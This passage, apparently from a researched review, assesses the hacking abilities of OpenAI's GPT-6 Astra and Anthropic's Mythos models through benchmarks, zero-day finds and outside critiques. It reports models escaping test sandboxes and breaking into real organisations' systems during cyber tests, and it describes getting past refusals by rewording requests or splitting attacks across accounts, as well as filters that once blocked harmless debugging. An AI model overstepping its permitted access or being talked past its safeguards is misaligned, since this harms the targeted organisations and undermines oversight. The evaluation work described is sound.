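Irregular's findings support OpenAI's claims that Astra finds and exploits unknown flaws in real products and is far better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. But only OpenAI has reported a complete break of a fully protected product, which is the result that matters most for the rating. The companies and volunteers who maintain the browser and the kernel have received OpenAI's reports, so outsiders may be able to check the results once the fixes are out.

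OpenAI did include Irregular's unfavourable findings in its own system card. The Critical rating also led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, though a reputation for unmatched hacking ability helps to sell security products. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside commentary, disputes several of OpenAI's claims about the model's good behaviour, but accepts the Critical rating more confidently than any other claim.

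### Are two products "many"?

OpenAI has not published how many systems count as "many" or which ones count as "critical". It is reasonable to call a browser and a kernel critical, since they run on a huge number of computers, including some in hospitals and power stations, but it isn't clear that two products count as "many".

The case for the rating has to combine several results. Astra defeated full protections in the two expert-supervised tests. On Sandbox Bench, the newer V8 flaws and Irregular's challenges, it exploited unknown flaws in a wide variety of software, but mostly with fewer protections. The threshold requires both at once, so the rating depends on an inference that Astra can defeat full protections across a wide variety of software. The inference is fairly good, because a model that can find new flaws almost anywhere and has defeated full protections twice can probably defeat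 them elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the rating in softer terms than the policy does. The overview says that "with the right tools and access" Astra can exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The policy's wording is "hardened real-world critical systems" and "without human intervention". The published evidence fits the softer description better. In the browser test, for instance, people noticed that Astra had broken into an incomplete version and sent it back to try again.

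OpenAI has a good reason to give the rating before the evidence is complete. It treats its test results as a lower bound, because better prompting or longer runs might bring out more ability, and a rating that is too low would mean releasing a dangerous model with weak protections. The rating is best read as a decision about safeguards, not as a measurement showing that Astra can break into most hardened systems.

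Since September, there has been more evidence that a model could reach Critical the other way, by carrying out a new end-to-end attack from a high-level goal. AISI's Zero Energy result fits this description well, except that no security team was defending the network and some protections were off.

### What customers can actually use

An ordinary customer cannot get this performance from Astra. OpenAI states that its results on the newer V8 flaws came from Daybreak Blue access, not the default version of the model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue removes system-level safeguards for approved defenders, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The GPT-5.6 Sol decoy test also ran without production safeguards.

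The system card reports that Astra, with its default safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code showing that a flaw can be used. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The completion rate for requests to simulate attacks for testing rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue customers still got full answers to only 3.5% of a more sensitive set of requests, which included building chains of exploits.

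Astra's protections can fail. When OpenAI tested the model without the additional filters used in production, it refused 91.5% of adversarial cyber prompts. Four outside companies tested the complete set of safeguards and found no way past them that OpenAI considered serious. OpenAI itself found new ways to get the model's help with exploits and added protections against them. It also recognises that a user could split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, which is harder to detect than one obviously malicious request.

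OpenAI has since made a stronger model for some defenders. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model's first users were selected Daybreak Red customers. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. In OpenAI's tests on known Linux flaws, it reproduced 1,724 and wrote working exploits for 948, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software.

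GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla's classification is outside evidence that the model can find serious flaws. The Linux exploits are a better measure of its ability to write exploits, but those results come only from OpenAI.

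## What has Anthropic concluded about its models?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, largely because of its hacking ability, although Anthropic's safety policy did not require this. Five months later, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public with safeguards, two days after rating it Critical.

### Before Mythos Preview

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues work on Anthropic's red team, which tests the company's models by using them to carry out attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), they wrote that a few months earlier, language models could exploit only fairly unsophisticated flaws, and a few months before that, the models could not find any nontrivial flaws. By that account, their ability to find and exploit flaws began to improve in 2025. The paper gives no test scores for the 2025 models.

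Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in early 2026, found serious flaws in nearly every kind of software Anthropic tested. Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the Firefox flaws that Anthropic found with the model and reported. But when Opus 4.6 had to write exploits without help, its success rate was close to zero. In March, Anthropic described the model as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". By April, that description no longer fitted the company's newest model.

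### The same Firefox flaws, two models

The clearest comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview uses flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control of the program in 29 other attempts.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the test gives the model 50 groups of crashes and five attempts starting from each, 250 in all. To succeed, the model must read a secret and copy it somewhere else, which requires arbitrary code execution. If the 181 successes came from these 250 attempts, as seems likely, the model succeeded 72% of the time.

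Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model had started from, so its 72% success rate doesn't mean it can exploit 72% of Firefox's flaws. Anthropic then ran a version of the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The 181 successes therefore show that Mythos Preview is very reliable at exploiting a few promising flaws, but they are weak evidence of how well it can exploit others.

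That kind of reliability may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one exploitable flaw to break into the program. The test also required models to pick the right flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, scored higher after Anthropic removed the two best flaws, which suggests that picking a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic's researchers guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the best flaws, spent its effort on them and failed, and that without them it explored others it could handle.

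The target was also easier to exploit than a real browser because it was Firefox's JavaScript engine, the counterpart of Chrome's V8, without the sandbox and other outer protections.

### The OSS-Fuzz ladder

In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that someone has already found. In another of Anthropic's internal tests, the model looks for crashes itself in about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that feeds software random input to expose flaws. The model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produces on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a complete hijack at tier 5, where the attacker controls what the program does next.

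| Result | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 150–175 each | 595 at tiers 1 and 2 together |
| Tier 2 | about 100 each | included above |
| Tier 3 | 1 each | a handful at tiers 3 and 4 together |
| Tier 4 | 0 | included above |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as its predecessors, but the larger change was in complete hijacks, the most severe outcome, which rose from none to ten. All ten hijacked programs were fully up to date. Ten hijacks from 7,000 entry points is a small share, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody knows how many of those entry points lead to an exploitable flaw.

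Older tests no longer measured the improvement well. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, where models only need to cause a crash, it scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, a respectable gain but much smaller than the one on the Firefox test.

### New flaws: what worked and what failed

The red team turned to zero-days because the benchmarks were nearly saturated and a model might remember the solution to a known flaw. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of zero-days within weeks, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Carlini and colleagues add that the model could exploit flaws in all of these when a user asked it to.

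The best documented case involves FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running that service. This took several hours, with no human involvement after the first request. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw only with a person guiding it.

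Anthropic writes that every exploit it discusses for a new flaw worked against a fully hardened system with all defences enabled. In the FreeBSD case this is true but a little misleading, because the protections that would normally have stopped the attack happened not to cover that part of the code. The researchers might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if the model had not produced a working exploit, and they give this as a reason for defenders to write exploits too.

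Linux was harder to exploit. After several thousand scans, the model had found a number of flaws in the kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them because the kernel has several layers of defence. It succeeded only with local attacks, in which someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine gains full control of it. Nearly a dozen of these attacks combined two, three or four flaws, for example using one to learn where the kernel keeps its data and another to change that data.

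The phrase "every major operating system" therefore covers attacks of very different severity. A local exploit is valuable to an intruder who has already got into a machine, but it does not let a stranger break in over the internet.

The model also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it found in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate. The worst flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely but not take them over. In outside tests that Anthropic describes in the system card, the model escaped sandboxes that had known flaws or careless settings, but it found no new way out of one that was properly configured and up to date.

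#### Checking claims about unfixed flaws

Outsiders could check little of this in April because the maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from its unpublished reports. When it releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact document in April. The team acknowledges that a matching hash doesn't show whether the report is correct.

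Anthropic also paid security professionals to review reports before it sent them to maintainers. The reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. The company extrapolated from that sample to estimate over a thousand critical flaws. The number of working exploits was certainly much smaller.

### Known flaws

Anthropic's red team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to choose the ones that could be exploited. The model chose 40, then tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded.

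In Anthropic's test, the model exploited more than 20 of 100 flaws, a total that includes the 60 it passed over. On ExploitGym, it exploited only 12 of 193 kernel flaws, or 6%, even with protections off. There it had at most two hours per run and had to use the assigned flaw, whereas in Anthropic's test it could choose its targets, combine flaws and keep going for much longer. As with the model's two V8 scores, the higher figure is probably closer to what a patient attacker could do.

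This figure is too high for two reasons. First, the model had probably seen some of these flaws discussed in training, and for a few it referred to published explanations of how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the model had written equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws, though most of those were still secret when they made the argument. Second, the two exploits they describe in full need a permission that ordinary users don't have on most hardened machines.

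Another Anthropic study, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), distinguishes crashing a computer from taking control of it. Mythos crashed the computer with 18 of 21 kernel flaws and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours. From 18 Firefox security fixes, it produced eight exploits that ran arbitrary code. Fewer than half of the flaws in each set led to a working exploit, but an attacker who reads each month's fixes needs only one working exploit.

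### Cost, time and human help

The red team describes two kernel exploits in full. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, one cost under $1,000 and the other under $2,000. The model finished the cheaper one in half a day and the other in less than a day. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a skilled researcher days to weeks, and professional testers told them that some of the model's other exploits would have taken weeks.

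Those prices cover only the successful attempts. If the failed attempts on the 40 chosen flaws cost as much as the successful ones, and about half succeeded, an attacker would pay roughly twice as much per working exploit. The same applies to finding new flaws. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. It was one of a thousand runs, which together cost nearly $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

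The amount of human steering varied from case to case. For a typical search, the researchers gave the model a program in an isolated environment and a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file, and had another copy discard trivial findings. After the first prompt, nobody intervened while the model worked on the FreeBSD exploit or the kernel n-days. But people chose the targets, designed the set-up, and spent several days checking and writing up the two kernel exploits.

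Researchers were more involved in the browser exploits. Mythos Preview found the flaws and built the core of each exploit alone, and researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One result was a web page that could give an attacker control of the operating system of anyone who opened it. This work is a weaker demonstration of autonomy than OpenAI's later browser test, in which experts could point out that the target was the wrong version but could not suggest methods.

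Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This anecdote is the closest the post comes to evidence of uplift. The team doesn't say how many engineers tried or failed, and these were software professionals at the company that made the model, using it without blocks.

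### Why Anthropic limited the model to partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use Mythos Preview for cybersecurity work only. The company's examples of that work, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, include looking for flaws in partners' systems, testing programs without their source code and carrying out practice attacks.

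Cheng and colleagues call Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for its limited release. The red team expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, once developers routinely used it to fix flaws before releasing software. In the short run, it thought attackers could gain more if AI companies released such models carelessly. Restricting Mythos Preview was a way to get the most important software fixed before others had a similar model.

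The size of the head start this gave is unclear. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview within weeks, but on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 was far behind at the last stages of an exploit.

#### A decision outside the safety policy

Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the policy's third version. The assessment in the system card covers the risks of known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low overall. Cyber attacks are not part of this assessment. Anthropic covers them in a separate chapter and says in a footnote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible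 Scaling Policy requirements".

OpenAI says Astra met its written definition of Critical, and outsiders can dispute that. Anthropic based its decision on its own judgement of the test results, and has published no threshold that later models must stay below. Anthropic could therefore act on the evidence in April without showing that the model met a definition. It could also have released the model, or could widen access to the next one, without breaking its policy.

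A model's formal rating is also a poor guide to how widely Anthropic released it. Anthropic sold the model with the highest possible rating to the general public with filters, but released the one with no cyber rating only to a small group of partners.

Hacking ability does affect Anthropic's policy indirectly. A model that acts against its developers' intentions can do more damage if it is good at breaking into computers, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview in April. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In the system card for its 5.1 models, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber tests, including some in which its own models broke into real organisations' systems.

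### Mythos 5 and its successors

Anthropic wrote in April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to offer equally capable models safely. It planned to block the public from using such models to write exploits, and to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In June it released the next generation, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users.

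| Date | Model | Anthropic's conclusion about its cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development, "only modestly above" Mythos Preview |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | As good as Mythos 5 or better on Anthropic's own tests, and well ahead of Opus 5 on almost all of them |
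| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering |

In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic calls the model its most capable on cyber tasks up to then, but the gain over Mythos Preview was small compared with the gain from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This may be partly because some tests left little room for improvement. A model that already succeeds on 72% of attempts at the Firefox test can gain at most 28 percentage points. ExploitBench and ExploitGym did have room, as Astra's scores showed in September.

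Anthropic improved Opus 5's ability to find software flaws without a matching improvement in its ability to exploit them. In the model's system card, Anthropic writes that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that its skills probably come from general improvement. The red team had given the same explanation for Mythos Preview, so a lack of special training can't be why Opus 5 lags at exploits. Turning a flaw into an exploit seems to take more general ability than finding one, or a different mix of abilities.

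Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, the Firefox flaws, ExploitGym and a newer benchmark called CyScenarioBench. It also tested Mythos 5.1 on the first four, and Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on each.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 published flaws in a test called CVE Rediscovery. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Both models may have read about some of these flaws in training. The test measures only discovery, so it can't show whether Mythos 5.2 writes exploits better than Mythos 5.1 does.

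#### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters detect a request for an exploit or a practice attack, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. A member of the public who asks Fable for an exploit should thus get an answer from a much weaker model.

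This arrangement depends on the filters recognising the request. If they miss one, the user gets an answer from a model with Mythos's ability, whereas in April the public had no access to such a model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. Both can be true if the filters had been blocking a lot of harmless work, such as debugging, but the drop alone doesn't show which requests now get through.

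Access to Mythos has widened too. In April, Anthropic limited it to a small set of chosen partners. By November, organisations could apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and business customers outside the programme could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and tracks the fixes. According to Pogorelec, the product does only this, so these customers can use the model to find flaws without getting open access to its ability to write exploits.

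## How have outside experts judged Anthropic's claims about Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed large improvements in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Outside experts have mostly accepted the claim about exploiting flaws, but many doubt the claim about finding them because older and cheaper models were already good at that.

Anthropic gave these abilities as its main reason for keeping Mythos from the public, so the restriction would have achieved little if models that anyone could buy did the same work. Sceptics pointed to small open models that recognised the same flaws, a disappointing scan of the program curl, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several tests. Some also accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing.

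### Small models and the showcased flaws

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort published a widely cited rebuttal, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort founded AISLE, a startup that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws.

All eight models spotted the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had exploited to take over a server remotely. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and only one model explained it completely.

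Another researcher, Chase Brower, then pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the fix. Fort reran the test three times on each version of the code. The table gives the results for the six models with a full set of runs, along with Fort's grades for their answers on OpenBSD.

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the fixed code as safe | OpenBSD grade |
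|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 attempts on the fixed code. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and only one contains a serious flaw. A model that caught the flaw but also flagged two thirds of the safe functions would report 667 problems, and a person would have to work out which one was real. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the fixed function closely resembles the flawed one and, as Fort acknowledges, the prompt may have nudged the models towards finding something.

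The test also didn't require the models to search a program for the flaw. Fort gave each model the faulty function and some background on it, and the OpenBSD prompt named the kind of arithmetic to check. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and a general request to find a flaw.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to expose their weaknesses), describes an experiment in which models had to do part of the search for flaws themselves. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, told several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which files to examine but gave no hints about what was wrong. None of them found either of the two flaws. They still mostly failed when Semgrep pointed them to the exact function.

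Semgrep's result is good evidence that the hints accounted for much of the success in Fort's test, but weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws. Anthropic's OpenBSD discovery came from one of a thousand runs, and an older model might also succeed once in a thousand.

AISLE's wider record supports Fort's argument better than the small-model test does. Fort reports that since mid-2025 the company's system has used a range of models to find more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in a single security release of OpenSSL, encryption software used across much of the internet. A well-designed system could evidently find serious flaws in well-tested software before Mythos Preview existed. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models inside such a system.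 The company made no similar claim about the OpenBSD flaw.

Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw but never had them build an exploit. The flaw gives an attacker too little room to deliver the whole attack at once, so Mythos Preview delivered it in pieces. None of the small models suggested this. Several proposed other workarounds, which nobody has tested. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may stand apart in this kind of inventiveness. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second replication that left the same possibility open.

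Fort responds that defenders need reliable discovery and fixes, and seldom need a finished exploit. But the small models' main weakness was false alarms, which a working exploit rules out.

### One flaw in curl

For almost thirty years, Daniel Stenberg has led the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in nearly every phone, car and television. Someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project, and Stenberg received the report in May 2026.

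The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's security team agreed with one of them and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the last was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI later counted that bug as a false positive too, which makes the scan look slightly worse than it was. The report also described, with almost no mistakes, about twenty bugs that it did not class as security flaws.

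Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools. Three other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. He acknowledged that the earlier tools ran when there were easier bugs left to find and that curl is only one project. He also thinks modern AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than older kinds of scanner.

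Later events have undermined the argument by defenders of Anthropic's claims that curl had few flaws left to find because people have tested it so thoroughly. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl up 2026 summary* that by late May curl had twelve confirmed flaws waiting for its next release, a record for the project. The Mythos scan had found one of them. Fort says in a comment on the penetration tester's essay that AISLE scanned curl after the project had fixed that flaw and found six more, all of which received official records. By November the project had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, about thirty of them from the first half of the year.

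The code that Mythos Preview scanned therefore probably still contained dozens of flaws. The model might have found more of them with more tries, since a single scan is a small effort compared with months of work by many researchers. Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could find. The later discoveries fit better with the explanation that any one scan misses a lot and that different tools catch different flaws.

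The curl scan only looked for flaws, so it doesn't show how well the model writes exploits. As far as anyone knows, the model didn't miss any serious flaws in curl. In May, Stenberg noted that curl's most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023.

In November Anthropic scanned curl again, this time through OSS Scanner, its service for open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, goes through the 45 vulnerabilities it claimed:

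| Curl's verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five of those problems were security flaws. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a security flaw, which partly explains the low number. Stenberg says the reports are high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

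In Epoch AI's view, Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. The low rate of outright mistakes in these figures fits that view, but the poor judgement of severity does not. In April, by contrast, reviewers paid by Anthropic agreed with most of the model's severity ratings. The two results may come from different models, since Anthropic has not disclosed which one runs the scanner. Curl is also an unusually hard case, because researchers have already removed the obvious flaws and many of the remaining ones are borderline.

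### Was GPT-5.5 just as good?

GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and performed about as well on several tests. Critics objected that if a public model was just as capable and no catastrophe followed its release, Anthropic's warnings looked exaggerated. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, the blog Point Estimate set out the fullest version of this objection.

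Much of the apparent tie came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI first tested an early version, but the partners who got access on 7 April received a stronger one, which later did better on AISI's simulated networks. Epoch AI concludes that people who called the two models equal weren't necessarily wrong, because they were describing the early version.

Some tests were also too easy to show a difference. On CyberGym, where a model only has to crash the program, even the stronger version was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Scores can level off well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's flaws have descriptions too vague to work from. It also suspects that unclear instructions lower scores, since leading models can crash more than 95% of the programs when they are allowed to use any flaw.

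The penetration tester adds that most of the tests that showed a tie measured general hacking or work with known flaws, whereas Anthropic's boldest claims were about finding and exploiting new ones. XBOW, a security company with early access, tested whether models could find weaknesses in websites. Mythos Preview did substantially better than GPT-5.5 when the models had only the source code and could not probe the live site. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which Mythos Preview did better at finding flaws, but the test was XBOW's own, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details of the company's benchmark. XBOW also thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes because it costs much less.

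A lower cost matters less if the cheaper model can't write the exploits. GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview at writing complete browser exploits on ExploitBench, but much closer on ExploitGym, which covers a wider range of software. The claim that the two were equal at writing exploits is wrong, but less wrong than the ExploitBench result alone suggests.

GPT-5.5's uneventful release is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the model's full ability, because ordinary customers used it behind filters that blocked exploit requests.

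### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's June 2026 review is the broadest outside assessment. Its researchers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and fitted a straight line to the progress of models since early 2025. They measured how many months ahead of this line each new model was. For example, if the index normally rose by two points a month, a model 14 points above the line would be seven months ahead of trend.

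| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, as released to partners | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain. The overlap somewhat exaggerates that uncertainty, because both estimates use the same trend line and an error in it would move them in the same direction.

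Although the index combines fifteen benchmarks, Epoch AI notes that much of Mythos Preview's gain came from four: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic built SCONE-Bench from 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited all of them, but it had up to eight attempts at each and its training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts, so SCONE-Bench is the weakest evidence of the four. Outside researchers designed the other three, although Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

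Some of the benchmarks don't concern exploits. One tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks, and another whether they can translate plain instructions into computer commands. But the tests that moved the index most do require models to break into something, and Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development fits those tests well.

If the old trend had continued, a typical leading model would have caught up with Mythos Preview, which had a seven-month lead, around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra overtook it in early September, and by a wide margin on exploit tests. Mythos Preview now looks more like the first sign of faster progress than a one-off, though GPT-6 Astra could also have been unusually far ahead.

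### More discoveries, or more searching?

Epoch AI was much less sure how far Mythos Preview had advanced the discovery of flaws. It had no suitable public test, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed each month. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

But people were also searching much harder for flaws. Anthropic had offered its partners and others up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI was funding similar work. A company that usually finds ten flaws a month may well find thirty if it searches ten times as much with the tools it already has. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview may be as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that its lead over earlier models on a fixed budget is unclear.

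Mozilla published the most detailed figures of any partner. It announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. The security writer Bruce Schneier called this "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

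Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rated 180 of the 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in Firefox as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. SecurityWeek's earlier *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had inferred that many were probably minor, because only three of the officially recorded flaws in Firefox 150 named Claude as their source. The number was that low because Mozilla had grouped its internal finds under a few shared records.

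Mozilla rates a flaw's severity by the kind of crash it causes and assumes that an attacker with enough time might find a way to use it. It generally doesn't build exploits, so a high rating doesn't mean that the flaw can be exploited. An attacker would also have to combine most high-severity flaws with others to take over the browser. The logs showed that the model repeatedly tried one way out of Firefox's sandbox and failed because Mozilla had already blocked it with a change to the browser's design.

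Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's own team found the other 111, about a third each with Mythos, other models and older techniques. In total, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423, or nearly three quarters.

The surge is impressive, but Mozilla has not said how much searching it did with each model. It credits both better models and its own improved system for directing them, which runs tests to confirm each suspected bug. Mozilla also writes that Mythos Preview is "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers, and that the model found nothing an elite human could not have found. Mozilla is a partner of Anthropic, which gives it some reason to be generous. It also has a reason to present the hundreds of flaws it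 has just disclosed in its product as good news.

Cloudflare, which runs and protects a large share of the world's websites, tried Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that other leading models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they would describe an interesting bug and then stop. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit and run it to show that it worked. This made its findings easier to act on, because engineers spent less time wondering whether a bug was real.

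Cloudflare's account supports the view that the big advance was in exploits, but the company published no counts. Epoch AI drew on Cloudflare's report, so the two assessments are not independent. Cloudflare also found that the model was inconsistent in refusing legitimate requests. In one case, the model confirmed several serious bugs and then declined to write a demonstration exploit, but gave a different answer when the request was reworded. Partners had a version without the extra safeguards of public models, and Cloudflare concluded that such refusals alone could not protect the public.

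Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, says in its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) that frontier AI did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Hundreds of the company's engineers were assessing the models at the time, so the comparison doesn't measure what a model does alone. The company has never separated Mythos Preview's contribution from that of the OpenAI models it was also using. In May, the company's *A New Era of Security* (2026) repeated the comparison and named GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7 alongside Mythos.

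Palo Alto Networks' findings in its own products are firmer evidence. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 75 flaws in them, more than seven times its usual monthly number. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company officially disclosed 26 that month, compared with about five normally. These figures show that the new models and the extra effort were useful together, but not how much each contributed.

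### Was it marketing?

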